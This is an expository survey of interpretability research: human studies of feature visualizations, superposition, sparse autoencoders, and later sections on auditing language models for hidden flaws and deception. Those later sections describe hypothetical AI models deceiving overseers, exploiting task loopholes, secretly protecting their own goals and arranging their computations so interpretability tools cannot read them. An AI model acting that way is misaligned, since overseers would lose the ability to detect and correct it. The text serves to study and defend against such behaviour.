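In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 percent of the time when the images at the sides were optimized pictures, and 92 percent of the time when they were photographs. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. With no images at the sides, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the optimized pictures.

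People did learn something from the pictures. If they knew the answer in some trials and guessed with even odds in the rest, 82 percent correct means they knew it in 64 percent of trials, and 92 percent correct means they knew it in 84 percent.

A second experiment with 23 people varied how many images appeared. People shown only one strongly activating image scored about 65 percent when it was an optimized picture and 73 percent when it was a photograph. With nine of each kind, as in the steps above, they scored 72 percent with optimized pictures and 91 percent with photographs. The semantic dictionaries of 2018 and the atlases of 2019 usually show one picture per unit or grid cell. After the same correction for guessing, people shown one optimized picture knew the answer in only about 30 percent of trials.

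Borowski and colleagues also tested whether reading the pictures takes expertise and whether publications show unusually clear units. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Units picked out as interpretable in the 2017 article gave slightly better scores than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage in a test about photographs. The researchers answered, reasonably, that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. But participants can also choose correctly without knowing what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to fur and its nine top photographs all show dogs. If one of the two new photographs shows a dog, a participant can match dog to dog without noticing the fur. Optimized pictures were supposed to be better at separating what causes a unit to fire from what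 merely appears alongside it, and this experiment did not test that.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people tell which part of an image activates a channel of InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates the channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. The square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 percent of the image, and had the average color of the pixels it hid. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. With a photograph of a dog, this requires knowing whether the channel responds to the dog's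 fur or to its eyes.

The study used 323 crowdworkers, with 50 people in each of its five main conditions. The channels came from nine layers. The researchers also worked out how well simple rules would do without any knowledge of the unit.

| Help or rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People with no reference images | 60% |
| People with optimized pictures | 67% |
| People with photographs, a mixture of photographs and pictures, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 to 67% |
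| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the part with less contrast | 63% |

Any kind of help was better than none, but the optimized pictures were not significantly better than the other kinds. Olah and his co-authors had recommended looking at optimized pictures and photographs together. In this task, however, the combination did no better than photographs alone.

People probably scored 60 percent without help because covering the most prominent object with a square usually affects the unit's activation. The optimized pictures raised the score by about seven points. The two lead authors also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percent better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

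The task has weaknesses that could hide a real advantage for feature visualizations. A square cannot closely fit a curved edge or a thin stripe, and in some photographs the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts. People did better when the difference was larger. If even an expert can rarely get far above 70 percent, all the methods will score about the same. The uncertainty on each score was three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. It does rule out the large advantage that people would expect if the visualizations isolated causes.

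People's accuracy varied more with the unit than with the kind of help they were given. One easy unit seemed to respond to yellow and black, which people could see in nearly every image. For most units, they did only a little better than chance.

### Moderate activations and newer networks

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the earlier task, with two new photographs and no squares, to compare nine networks. The results counted against the crisper-concepts hypothesis. The study was also a much larger test of the pictures, with more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

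Photographs were more helpful than optimized pictures in every network where the researchers compared the two. They left out vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make optimized pictures for them. The usual settings suited InceptionV1, so to be fair to the other networks, they adjusted the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. Optimized pictures still tended to be less helpful in more accurate networks, while photographs showed no such trend.

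The feature visualizations of one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still less than photographs did. The improvement fits the view that noise patterns are part of the problem, because such training should leave fewer of them for the search to find.

The researchers then made the questions harder for two of the networks. In the easy version, the new photographs came from the very ends of the unit's ranking. In the next version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile. That is still a strong example by ordinary standards, though about 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs to help them, and nearly to chance when they had optimized pictures.

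This is probably the most damaging result in the study for anyone who labels units from pictures. Most photographs a network processes activate a given unit less strongly than the top 1 percent do, so a label based on the unit's peak may be useless for predicting how it responds to them. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top to suggest that units behave differently there, which would have made the test unfair. Units that were easy to interpret in the easy version of the test did not reliably stay so in the harder ones.

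### A flaw in the test, and a better one

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, published in 2026, reports a control experiment that revealed a flaw in the task. The experiment replaced the strongly activating photographs at the side with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking. These contain almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could apparently eliminate whichever new photograph looked like the weakly activating examples.

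People can often recognize a weakly activating image without learning much about what a unit detects. In an experiment in *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, people could learn to predict the least activating images from the most activating ones in InceptionV1's first layer, but not in later layers, where the two sets often look unrelated.

The flaw affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent on the ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer. Once the control scores are subtracted, the transformer is ahead, with about 27 points against 23. But that ranking also depends on how the scores are corrected. People could gain at most 40 points over the control on the ResNet-50 and about 46 on the transformer, and on both they gained a little under 60 percent of what was possible. It is safest to conclude that the test found no clear difference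 between the networks.

This shortcut does not explain why photographs worked better than optimized pictures in 2020, because photographs also worked better when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

The 2026 researchers replaced the task with two others. They showed people an optimized picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it, and heat maps of where it fires in them. People then either clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature, or described it in words. For the clicks, a score of 50 means a spot with average activation and 100 means the spot with the highest. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers:

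| Network | Click score | Confidence in descriptions, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labeled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 3.68 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. They classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the two label-trained networks, but each scored lower than the label-trained network of the same size.

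These results weaken one defense of the crisper-concepts hypothesis, namely that tests of single units miss concepts spread over many neurons. The 2026 study instead tested directions found with sparse autoencoders, and the stronger networks still did worse. This is not conclusive, because the study covered only six networks and the directions depend on how well the autoencoders worked. The study also did not test optimized pictures on their own, since every participant saw them with photographs and heat maps.

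DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the highest confidence. The 2023 study found a similar mismatch for optimized pictures. People's confident answers were more often right in almost every network when they had photographs to help them, but in two networks at most when they had optimized pictures. An auditor who feels sure of a label after looking at a picture therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

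### How networks respond to the pictures

Poor scores do not prove that the pictures are wrong, because people may misread a good picture. In *Don't trust your eyes*, first released in 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran a test without human participants. They checked whether InceptionV1 processes an optimized picture the way it processes photographs of the same thing.

They chose the network's output units, because each one stands for a known class. If the picture for the "cat" output really shows what the network looks for in cats, then cat photographs and the picture should activate similar units on the way to that output. To check this in each layer, the researchers measured how similar the activations were for three pairings:

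- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, which gives the highest similarity one could expect
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane, which gives the similarity of unrelated images
- a photograph and the optimized picture for the same class

They then rescaled the results so that unrelated photographs score 0 and photographs of the same class score 1. Suppose the similarity in some layer is 0.5 for two cat photographs, 0.1 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.12 for a cat photograph and the visualization for cats. The visualization is 0.02 above the unrelated pair, and the two reference points are 0.4 apart, so it scores 0.02/0.4, or 0.05.

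In the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the feature visualizations scored about 0. In many of these layers, the activations from a cat photograph were no more similar to those from the cat visualization than to those from a pizza photograph. The scores rose only in the last third.

Some mismatch between optimized pictures and photographs is harmless. An optimized picture has no natural background and may repeat the same part many times, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that it can differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the mismatch extends to layers that the 2017 article described as responding to parts of objects. So even with regularizers, the pictures seem to activate much of the network in ways that photographs do not.

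The check covers only output units. Running it on a hidden unit such as the fur detector would require someone to choose a set of photographs that represent "fur". Like the randomization tests for saliency maps, it can only expose a bad method, so a picture that passes might still mislead.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations while keeping its accuracy almost the same, so they consider the visualizations unreliable for outside auditors.

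Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognizable images with repeated patterns and artifacts. They report that their own method, which is based on matching distributions, gives more understandable pictures on modern networks. But a network may still process a more understandable picture differently from a photograph, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method.

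### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

A better search might fix some of these problems. Geirhos and colleagues also asked what people could learn from a perfect one.

They treated a unit as a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation, and assumed that all input values and activations lie between 0 and 1. They also assumed that the search finds the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, and that the user knows both activations, f_max and f_min. In practice, users have less information than this. The user then applies any rule D to predict the activation for any other image.

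One rule needs no cleverness. Always predicting the midpoint between f_min and f_max can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every function f, there is another function f′ of the same type that has exactly the same two extreme images and activations, and for which

max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

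So for at least one image, the prediction is off by at least half the range.

Two units that each take a single input can have the same minimum and maximum but respond very differently in between. For x between 0 and 1, the functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both rise steadily from 0 to 1, so a perfect search for their lowest and highest values gives the same results for both. But at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999, so any single prediction for that point is off by at least 0.499 for one of them.

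The theorem holds for functions in general, neural networks, and networks that fit their training data as well as possible. It also holds for functions that always rise with their inputs, like the two in the example, and for functions made of flat pieces. A companion theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

A unit's extremes help predict its response to other images only under very strong assumptions about the unit. If its activation is constant, or is a linear function of a single input, the minimum and maximum determine it completely. With two inputs, they don't determine even a simple weighted sum. If a and b range from 0 to 1, then 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b are both lowest when a and b are 0 and highest when both are 1, but when a is 1 and b is 0, they give 0.9 and 0.1. An image for InceptionV1 has far more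 than two inputs. A tight enough limit on how fast the activation can change between similar images helps with the coarser task of predicting whether it will be high or low.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not contradict the 2020 experiment, in which people did much better than chance. Trained units may be far better behaved on real photographs than the functions in the proof. The theorem also covers only the two extreme images. A researcher who adds diverse pictures, photographs at many levels of activation and an inspection of the weights has more evidence. But certification needs a guarantee, and the theorem shows that those two images alone cannot provide one.

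*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses an example from Huszár to show that the image that activates a neuron most can differ greatly from its typical inputs. In the example, a neuron responds to random noise and fires more strongly the more probable an image is as noise. If each pixel varies around mid-gray, the most probable image is a plain gray square, because every pixel then has its most likely value. Actual noise never looks like that, since some pixels are always lighter and others darker. Feature visualization would therefore produce a gray square, while the images that activate the neuron in practice would look like static.

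### Which warnings of 2017 held up

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The experiments most clearly support their warning that optimization usually shows one extreme case, because people lost almost all of their ability to predict once the test moved slightly away from the extremes. They had also warned that a single picture can miss part of what a unit responds to, which fits the gains from showing more images in 2020. The better pictures from the network that resists adversarial examples fit their warning that the regularizer affects the result, though only indirectly.

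Other results go beyond the 2017 article, which presented photographs as a useful complement to optimized pictures. People predicted a unit's behavior better from photographs than from optimized pictures, and the optimized pictures showed no advantage when the task was about causes. InceptionV1 also processes optimized pictures very differently from photographs through most of its layers.

The experiments provide much less evidence about unit 55 and other polysemantic neurons, because the studies of 2020 to 2023 mostly drew their units at random and did not score mixed units separately from clear ones. Borowski and colleagues noticed, though, that the difficult channels tended to have diverse reference images or features that matched no human concept, as one would expect if some of them were mixtures.

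### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept most of these results, because they treat a picture as a suggestion of what a unit might do, which researchers then test by other means, rather than as proof. The baseball in the 2019 atlas, for example, led to the test on photographs of whales. Borowski and colleagues describe Olah's group as favoring a "natural science" approach, in which researchers study a network extensively and make empirical claims that stand until someone refutes them.

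Leavitt and Morcos, among the method's sharpest critics, largely agree about this use. They write that an interpretability method can supply the intuition behind a hypothesis without testing the hypothesis itself. They object that researchers often stop at the intuition. A striking picture can make people feel they understand something even if the picture is inaccurate, so they advise being more skeptical the more intuitive a result feels.

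They illustrate the alternative by improving one claim in steps:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. Nobody could refute this, because it is unclear what would count against it.
2. If such neurons matter, researchers should find some. This can be wrong, but finding them would not show that the network uses them.
3. If the neurons are necessary for the highest accuracy, deleting them should lower accuracy. This is a claim about causes, with a definite experiment.
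4. Deleting neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a curve direction that runs across many neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

Most claims in the feature visualization articles are close to the second step. The caption "this unit detects fur" is a claim that a fur-like unit exists. To reach the fourth step, a researcher would predict which classes lose accuracy without the unit and by how much, and state what result would show that the label is wrong. Zhou and colleagues came close to this in 2018 when they deleted the bed unit and measured how much accuracy each class lost.

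Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because others have shown that people can manipulate the dataset examples too.

The defenders' reply works well for finding faults, but it is a weaker argument for certification. Researchers test a hypothesis only if something suggests it, and the experiments show that the pictures give poor hints about what a unit does at ordinary levels of activation. Testing every unit would be affordable but would not solve this. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their task on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, but even a perfect score would show only that people can recognize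 images at the extremes of activation.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard and finds that newer methods, which change a network's insides and observe the effect, come closer to meeting it. The paper argues that these methods still fall short, because a claim about an internal fault needs a stable unit to act on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is hard to treat as a stable unit. If deleting it lowers accuracy on both, the result fits the label "cat", the label "car", and the possibility that the neuron was the wrong thing to label.

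## Polysemantic neurons after 2019: superposition, sparse features and audits of current models

In March 2020, *Zoom In* explained why a neuron like unit 55 makes the network around it hard to understand. Olah and colleagues wanted to explain InceptionV1 through circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. If a wheel detector has a large positive weight to a car detector in the next layer, a person can tell from that one number that wheels count as evidence for cars. If each neuron has five meanings, the same number stands for 25 connections, and nobody can consider them separately.

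Olah and colleagues also traced how one such mixture forms. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no clean car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. The researchers believed that the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, and they called it superposition.

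A later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars don't occur at the same position in an image. Many photographs show both, but the network runs its detectors separately at each position, so confusion should arise mainly where the two overlap, as when a dog leans out of a car window.

### Three features in two neurons

The idea is older than the cat and car neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Sanjeev Arora and his co-authors, who studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. Arora's group suggested that the list for a word with several senses, such as "bank", may be a sum of separate lists, one for each sense. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the AI company Olah helped found, tested whether small networks store more features than they have neurons.

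Suppose two neurons have to represent three features: cat, car and tree. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives directions that would work, using three colors in place of these features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three arrows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. To find how much two of them overlap, multiply the matching numbers and add. For cat and car this gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and for car and tree it gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Each feature therefore disturbs the other two by the same amount. (The neurons in this example can have negative activations, unlike those of InceptionV1.)

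Neuron 1 is ambiguous by itself. When its activation is −0.5, the image could contain a car or a tree. When its activation is 0, the image could contain nothing, or a car and a faint cat, whose contributions of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel. Someone who inspected neurons one at a time would call Neuron 1 polysemantic.

Both neurons together usually settle the matter. To read off a feature, multiply the two activations by the feature's direction, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. With a cat alone, the totals for cat, car and tree are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negatives with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. Errors appear when several features are active:

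| Image contains | Neurons 1 and 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, and a faint car of strength 0.4 | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, car and tree | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a strong cat and a faint car appear together, the calculation misses the car, and when both are at full strength, it reports each at half strength. A better calculation could correct both errors if at most two features were known to be active. No calculation can correct the last row, because adding equal amounts of all three features leaves both neurons unchanged, so an image with all three at equal strength produces the same activations as an empty one.

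The alternative is to give cat and car a neuron each and ignore trees. Suppose each feature is either absent or fully present, independently of the others, and the error of each arrangement is the sum of the squared errors in its readings. If each feature appears in 1 percent of images, the average error is about 0.00015 for the shared arrangement and 0.01 for the dedicated one. If each appears in half of the images, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so the dedicated arrangement is better. Sharing works better when features are rare, or "sparse", because they seldom appear in the same image.

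Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern by training small networks to store 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 numbers. When every feature was always present, a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped. An otherwise identical network without the final step that replaces negative values with zero never did this, because it could not discard the resulting interference.

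The researchers trained these networks on artificial data, so they knew the true features. For real networks, the evidence is indirect. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, as one would expect if features such as dog heads are rarer than features such as edges. Unit 55, which is far from the input, fits this pattern.

Another experiment by Elhage and colleagues may explain why people who predicted activations well at the extremes did so badly just below them. The researchers trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture. A person who labels the neuron from its top images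 would identify the main feature but be wrong about most of the cases in which the neuron fires. The researchers called the resemblance to real networks only suggestive.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing, but does not dispute the observation. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. For only 5,203 neurons (1.7 percent) did the explanation capture more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation, though a neuron can fail this test because the explanation was poor.

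The post describes three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition:

- The features may simply not line up with the neurons, in which case a rotation separates them perfectly. The random rotation in the 2017 Network Dissection experiment made units harder to read in this way without adding a single feature.
- The network may represent some things in a form that isn't a direction at all.
- The network may store a dense code, like the binary digits of a number, in which no part has a meaning of its own.

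A commenter on the post adds that people may lack the concept a unit tracks. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics, for example, might mistake a unit that tracks entropy for a polysemantic one.

The car in mixed4c shows that a network spread a clean feature over neurons that also represent other features. Even this doesn't quite establish superposition in the 2022 sense, which requires a layer to hold more features than neurons, because nobody had counted the features. The post's view that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks seems reasonable. If a layer of 832 channels holds only 500 features, a suitable rotation would give an auditor a complete list, but if it holds 10,000, the auditor needs more directions than there are neurons, which no rotation can provide.

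### Why safety researchers want the full list

Elhage and colleagues said explicitly that they studied the problem for safety reasons. They wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, but saw no established way to show it. With a complete list of a model's features, a person could make claims that begin with "no feature in this model". The need for a complete list is another form of the coverage condition, and superposition makes it hard to meet because a list of the model's neurons is no longer a list of its features.

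They also saw that it would be wrong to claim simply that a model has no deception feature. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, even if it is honest, so an auditor should expect to find a feature for it. The useful claim would be that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. That requires knowing how features combine, and there are far more combinations than features. With 1,000 features, of which at most three are active at once, there are about 167 million possible patterns of active features.

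*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. For frequent features, this follows from the arithmetic above. The case for safety-critical features is weaker, because training responds to how often a feature appears and how much it helps with the training task, and neither necessarily matches what an auditor cares about. A feature that matters only when a model has a chance to sabotage its overseers might be very rare in training and therefore likely to be mixed with others.

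Elhage and colleagues described two basic ways to deal with superposition, and hybrids of the two. The first is to train models without it, for example by penalizing activity in the hidden layer. This was easy in the toy models but made performance worse, and the researchers expected a large loss of performance in large language models. The second is to leave the model unchanged and search after training for the directions that represent its features. Most later work used the second approach.

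### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for the search is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the first. A basic version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text or many images, and record the activations h of one layer each time.
2. Feed h into a hidden layer much wider than h itself. Each unit of this layer, called a latent, computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative total with zero: f = max(0, E·h + b).
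3. Rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent: ĥ = D·f + c. The columns of D are the directions, each of length 1.
4. Adjust E, D, b and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty on total activity, so that only a few latents are active at a time.
5. Look at the inputs that activate each latent and give it a label.

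In the triangle example, a successful autoencoder with three latents would learn the three arrows. It would then represent the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as "car, strength 1", with the other two latents at zero.

In 2023 Olah said that he now regarded superposition as mainly an engineering problem. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), reports that Anthropic, which he heads, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial language models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic used another AI system to label the features. Researchers could also test a feature by amplifying it. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a picture or a list of top examples, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

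The same essay estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million would be 3 percent of a billion.

### What the penalty does to the list

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the method. In the triangle example, a photograph with a cat and a car gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). Three latents can rebuild this as cat 1 plus car 1, for a total activity of 2. An autoencoder with a fourth latent can point it along (0.5, 0.87) and rebuild the same activations with a total activity of 1. This halves the penalty, so training favors a "cat and car" latent when cats and cars often appear together, even though the original network has no such feature.

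The cat latent then does not activate on photographs that contain both. An auditor who used it to find every case in which the model recognizes a cat would miss those photographs, and the latent's top examples would not reveal the gap. In a closely related fault, called feature absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Features can also split when the autoencoder is made wider. One latent for dogs may be replaced by several for breeds or poses, so a feature count such as 30 million depends partly on the hidden-layer width the researchers chose.

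In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another problem with the penalty. Their version counted active latents, which controls how often latents fire on average but not how the firing is distributed. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 latents that fire on 1 percent of words on average. The penalty is the same whether all of them fire on 1 percent, or 990 fire on 0.5 percent and ten fire on 50.5 percent. In the second case, the ten busy latents account for half of all the firing. The researchers found that such latents often seem uninterpretable. An evaluator who checked every latent once could then find 99 percent of them clear while half of the activity remained unexplained. Smith and colleagues recommended weighting each latent by how often it fires. They also changed the penalty, which removed most of the busy latents but slightly reduced accuracy.

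Researchers can't easily check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features in a real model, because nobody knows what the right features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but such a low rate leaves little reason to trust the features that autoencoders find in real models.

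### Google DeepMind's comparison with a simpler method

Smith and colleagues had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether these did anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They chose the practical task of detecting harmful user requests to a chat model, a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights.

The simpler method was a linear probe, a single direction in activation space fitted to labeled examples. Fong and Vedaldi had fitted directions for concepts in a similar way in 2018. The competing detectors used one latent or at most a few dozen. Smith and colleagues expected the latent-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses every neuron can fit accidental patterns in its training data, while a handful of meaningful latents should capture the concept itself.

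They tested this with 3,850 prompts unlike the roughly 4,000 used to train the detectors. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training set. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty text in capital letters.

The probe scored 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A single latent could not fit even the training examples well. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

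Part of the problem was that the autoencoder did not fully rebuild the activations. A probe fitted to the rebuilt activations performed worse than one fitted to the originals, by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The missing information therefore mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, the cases safety researchers care about most.

Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or may have one that the autoencoder missed. They also reported that autoencoders helped them find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before fitting the probe, so part of the probe's success may be due to the autoencoder. Still, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research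 on sparse autoencoders and judged that the field had probably over-invested in them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions and found that simple methods could also expose accidental patterns in data. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) offers a partial rebuttal about steering, which means changing a model's behavior by turning features up or down. It reports that autoencoders perform nearly as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, if researchers select and label the features with supervision.

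An auditor who has labeled examples of harmful intent can fit a probe and has little need of an autoencoder. Autoencoders were appealing because they might find dangerous features that nobody had thought to label, and a comparison on a concept chosen in advance can't settle whether they do. The result does make this less likely, because harmful intent is an important concept that a simple direction captures almost perfectly, and the autoencoder did not isolate it.

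### Anthropic's audit and the "MRI for AI"

Amodei's essay, published in April 2025, a month after the DeepMind results, was much more hopeful. He described Anthropic's version of the auditing game that Olah's team had devised for image classifiers. A "red team" deliberately gave a language model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

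This is an advance on 2019, when the game was still an idea for measuring progress on networks like InceptionV1. The flaw was in how a language model pursues a task, which is much closer to what safety researchers fear than a classifier labeling cats and dogs as rifles. But the blue teams had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find, which an auditor of a new model would not know. It is also unclear from the account how much the interpretability tools contributed, since a team can discover a good deal by talking to the model. Measuring their contribution would require comparing teams with and without the tools over many planted flaws.

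In the long run Amodei wants a "brain scan" that is highly likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that the field would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Olah and Satyanarayan had already compared pictures of neurons to medical imaging in 2018.

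Like Hubinger's imperfect audit, a scan that detected most problems would lower the share of flawed models that reach the public, but it couldn't certify that any particular model was sound. Amodei also imagined developers scanning a model, treating the problems they found, and scanning it again to check progress, as doctors do with patients. The analogy works only if developers don't use the scan in training, because that could make the remaining problems harder to detect, whereas a drug that shrinks a tumor doesn't make the rest of it harder to see.

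### How much of a model an auditor would have to understand

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, argued against expecting high reliability from interpretability. He had once accepted the argument that people should look inside a model because a deceptive one can say whatever they want to hear but would find its internal computations much harder to fake. He now thought the difficulties of looking inside were just as serious. The tools leave errors, nobody has the true list of features to check them against, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

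The hardest problem he raised was proving a negative. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model to be sure that it has no circuit for deception. He was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. He wanted it to be one of several imperfect defenses, alongside tests of behavior and monitoring of what models write while they reason. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, summed up his position by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

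To get around the missing percentage, one reader proposed that if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This is a stronger form of Goh's 2019 test, because the readable version would replace the original. Another reader answered that existing explanations covered roughly 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of a model that they tried to explain. In a further reply, a reader doubted that even a good reconstruction would be safe, because the exact strengths of the latents can carry information that their labels leave out. For example, a latent labeled "car" has the same label whether its activation is 0.80 or 0.83, but later layers receive a different number.

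A more optimistic reader thought that so much understanding was unnecessary. The reader argued that a nearly aligned model will either help people align its successors or secretly protect its own goals, and that interpretability only has to tell these cases apart by showing whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. This rests on further assumptions, as the reader admitted, and it requires a trustworthy measure of deception. Probes might supply one. Smith and colleagues mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than autoencoders did. But a probe learns from labeled examples, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception by a model in a truly real-world setting. Researchers would have to train the probe on staged deception and hope that real deception is represented by the same direction in the model's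 activations.
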